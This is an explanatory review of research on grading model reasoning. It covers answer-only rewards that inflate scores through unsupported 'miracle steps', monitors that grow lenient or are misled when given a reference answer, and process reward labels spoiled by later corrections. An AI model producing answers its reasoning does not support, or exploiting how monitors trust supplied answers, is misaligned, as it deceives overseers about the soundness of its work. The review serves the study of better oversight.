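Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, show that grading only the final answer can inflate a model's score. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model, trained with a reward based only on the final answer, up to 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem. It got the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems. When a model judge also had to accept the reasoning, the figure fell to 26.7%. Luck could explain much of this gap, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

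But the model also did better than random guessing. When it had to answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. On the AIME, 64 random numbers would include the right answer for about 6% of problems.

To catch an answer that doesn't follow from the written reasoning, a reader has to read the reasoning without the stated answer, check each step for unstated corrections, and avoid filling in missing steps.

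### Twenty-four correct answers with an error

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* tests monitors on errors that models made on their own. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions in numbered steps. The questions, none of them multiple choice, came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Physicists checked 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 debated the errors in all 237. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

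In the end, 130 solutions had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but at least one false step. Of those 24, 22 had only harmless errors. In eight the errors were exploratory or repaired, in seven they were in side claims, and in seven they were slips that didn't affect the result. In one solution, the model claims that a quantity is 1, later calculates that it is *d*, and uses the right value. Another gets a wave's phase wrong, but the question asked only for its amplitude. In a third, a spurious factor of 1 or −1 appears twice and cancels.

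In the other two solutions, the argument for the answer fails. One question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is on its bridge. The model answered "down" because an amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity from frequency. The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many eigenvalues (characteristic values of an equation) lie below 14 in a theory with extra dimensions. The model counted one at zero and two others that it wrongly took to be equal. Those two are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the total of three was right.

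In most of the 24 solutions, the text still leads to the stated answer, so they are not mismatches. This includes solutions with a repair, a false side remark, or two slips that cancel. Even the eigenvalue solution implies the answer three, although for a bad reason. The violin solution comes closest to a mismatch, because a reader who distinguished the two quantities would find no support for the claim about frequency.

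The labels could also miss mismatches, because the researchers counted false statements as errors but not omitted derivations. A solution that gave the right answer without deriving it would be among the 130 as long as it stated nothing false.

It was also hard to agree on what was an error. The physicists' and models' labels matched on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of the solutions that both had labelled, but on whether there was an error in only 79.3%. The error labels differed for about 36 solutions, more than the 24 in the group. The lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24.

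### Telling the monitor the answer

Eight models, acting as monitors, then read each solution and reported whether it contained an error. They did this first without the reference answer, then with it and a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The table shows average results, partly calculated from other published figures.

| Solutions | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
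|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (83) | about 65% | about 95% |
| Correct answer, with an error (24) | about 52% | about 44% |
| Correct answer, no error (130) | 34.5% | 24.3% |

Giving monitors the answer raised detection by 29.9 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with a correct answer but unsound reasoning, it lowered detection by 8.3 points, with a 95% interval from −19.6 to +3.0. With so few solutions, this doesn't establish that the answer makes monitors worse, but it gives no sign that it helps. The monitors also flagged fewer of the sound solutions, so the answer seems to have made them more lenient towards correct answers, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

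The monitors did best on the two broken arguments, flagging them 88% of the time when they did not have the answer and 56% when they did. But two arguments are too few to estimate a general rate.

An overall score can hide a monitor's failure to catch flawed reasoning that ends in a correct answer. The researchers used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Supplying the answer raised this score from 0.637 to 0.796. But a program that flagged only wrong answers, without reading any reasoning, would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 sound ones. It would score (83/107 + 1) / 2 = 0.888 while missing all 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

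In a further test, the researchers changed only the supplied answer. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that each solution's answer was correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had previously found the exact first error without help. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the monitors passed the solution in 98 of those cases, compared with 2 when they had the true answer.

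Conversely, when the researchers supplied a wrong answer alongside 50 sound solutions, the flag rate rose by 58 points. In 165 of the 199 new flags, the monitor marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, although the reference labels listed no error there.

A monitor can reasonably trust an answer it has been told is correct, but a high score may then come mostly from comparing answers, which can't detect a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Even Claude Fable 5, the most accurate monitor without the answer, flagged 83.3% of the wrong solutions on its own but only 19.2% when the supplied answer agreed with them. A supplied answer could also agree with a wrong solution by accident, because 16 of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely had a wrong or defective reference answer.

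### Gaps that graders fill in

With only 24 natural cases, it is hard to tell which flaws graders miss. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) created 1,001 flawed mathematics solutions that still ended in the expected answer. They removed a fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

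The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems but were much worse at grading the flawed solutions. Claude Fable 5 detected 83.4% of the flaws, GPT-5 51.6% and o1 25.2%. These rates depend partly on what the researchers counted as a flaw. A shuffled solution still contains every step, so a teacher could reasonably give it full marks, although the instructions included a shuffled example with a grade of 1.

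The deleted steps are the most relevant flaw here because the remaining text may not lead to the answer. All nine models did poorly on them. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The altered solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the 15 miles was missing from the solution, but filled in the step itself by reasoning that the student must have used the figure "internally". A reader looking for mismatches must avoid filling in missing steps.

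People had the same difficulty as the models. In one test, 195 adults noticed 74.5% of all flaws but did little better than chance on deleted steps. They were given problems only from the easier school arithmetic set, so their overall score isn't directly comparable with the models' scores.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a correct answer made models lenient. They took solutions that four open models had wrongly passed and replaced the activations for the correct answer with those for a number one higher. The models then rejected 52% to 86% of the solutions. They were right to reject a wrong answer, but they had accepted the same flawed steps when the answer was correct.

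Models grading real schoolwork also miss such flaws. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026), a frontier model detected 84% of misconceptions behind students' correct answers, while a smaller model trained for the task detected 57%. Most of the failures came from two types of question in which a common mistake gives the right number.

Giving the grader specific things to look for may help. Mang and colleagues compared three ways of finding correct answers with unsound reasoning, using F1, a score that combines the share of flaws found with the share of flags that are right. ReasonFlux-PRM, which scores individual steps, got 0.38. A small model with a general list of flaws got 0.55, and one with a rubric written for each problem got 0.69. The rubric grader was also trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, so the rubrics may not account for all of the improvement.

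Many of the flaws in that test weren't mismatches either. Annotators counted 131 flaws in an earlier sample. The closest to mismatches were 21 "miracle steps", where the right expression appears without a derivation.

### How corrections spoil training labels

Models that score individual steps, called process reward models, need examples of right and wrong steps. Human labels are expensive, so developers often estimate them by having a model continue the solution several times from the step in question. If *K* continuations give the answers *a*₁, ..., *a_K*, the soft label is the share that are correct:

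soft label = (1/*K*) Σ 1(*aᵢ* = *a\**),

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The hard label is 1 if any continuation gives the correct answer, and 0 if none does.

A later correction can make a wrong step look right. Suppose a model writes "3 × 4 = 13" in the pens and notebook problem, and a developer samples eight continuations from that step.

| What the continuation does | Continuations | Final answer |
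|---|---|---|
| Carries the 13 forward | 3 | 18 |
| Writes that 3 × 4 is 12, then redoes the sum | 4 | 17 |
| Writes "13 + 5 = 17" without comment | 1 | 17 |

Five of the eight reach 17, so the soft label is 5/8, or 0.625, and the hard label is 1. A scoring model trained on the hard label learns to score 3 × 4 = 13 as a correct step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of score reflects what happens after a step, not whether the step is right.

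The problem remains even when a stronger model writes the continuations, because a stronger model can also correct more errors. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the labels often placed the first error too late. With the more capable of two models compared in the paper, this happened mostly on questions the model could usually solve.

Labelling a step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer can make a scoring model worse at finding errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on different labels and tested whether the models could find the first error in a solution or recognise that it had none. The average score was 40.1 out of 100 with 860,000 solutions labelled by continuations, 46.5 when a model judge labelled the same solutions, and 56.5 with 264,000 solutions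 labelled by people. Part of the reason is that a continuation can correct an earlier error and still reach the right answer, but a continuation can also go wrong after a correct step.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, try to remove the effect of corrections. A model judge checks each continuation that reached the right answer, and if it did so by explicitly revising the step, it counts as a failure for that step. In the example, four of the five successes become failures, and the soft label falls from 5/8 to 1/8.

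The researchers use the hard label, and the one remaining continuation is enough to keep it wrongly at 1. That continuation corrected the error silently, so a judge checking for explicit corrections may miss it. The judge is actually instructed, somewhat more broadly, to check whether the step is correct, so it may catch some of these cases. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) found that steps labelled correct despite very few successful continuations behave in training like mislabelled wrong steps.

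The repair still raised the labels' agreement with human labels from 61% to 68% when the continuations came from one 7-billion-parameter model. Agreement was at most 71% in any setting. On the same kind of error-finding test that Zhang and colleagues used, the repaired labels raised a scoring model's average from 30.4 to 44.3. Further training, in which the model's own predictions replaced labels that strongly conflicted with them, raised it to 57.4.

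In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The scoring model trained on the original labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. The model trained on repaired labels gave it 42.6, and further training lowered the score to 35.8.

Labeling the steps after an error causes a similar problem. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a later step wrong if it builds on the error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a new, sound approach. The silent correction "13 + 5 = 17" fits neither rule well, because it uses the wrong number but reaches the right total.

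Jia and colleagues label each solution only by whether its final answer is correct, then train a scoring model to infer which steps are responsible. They assume that a solution is correct only if every step is. This assumption fails when faulty reasoning reaches a correct answer. Training treats such a solution as having no errors, so the scoring model learns to accept its faulty steps.
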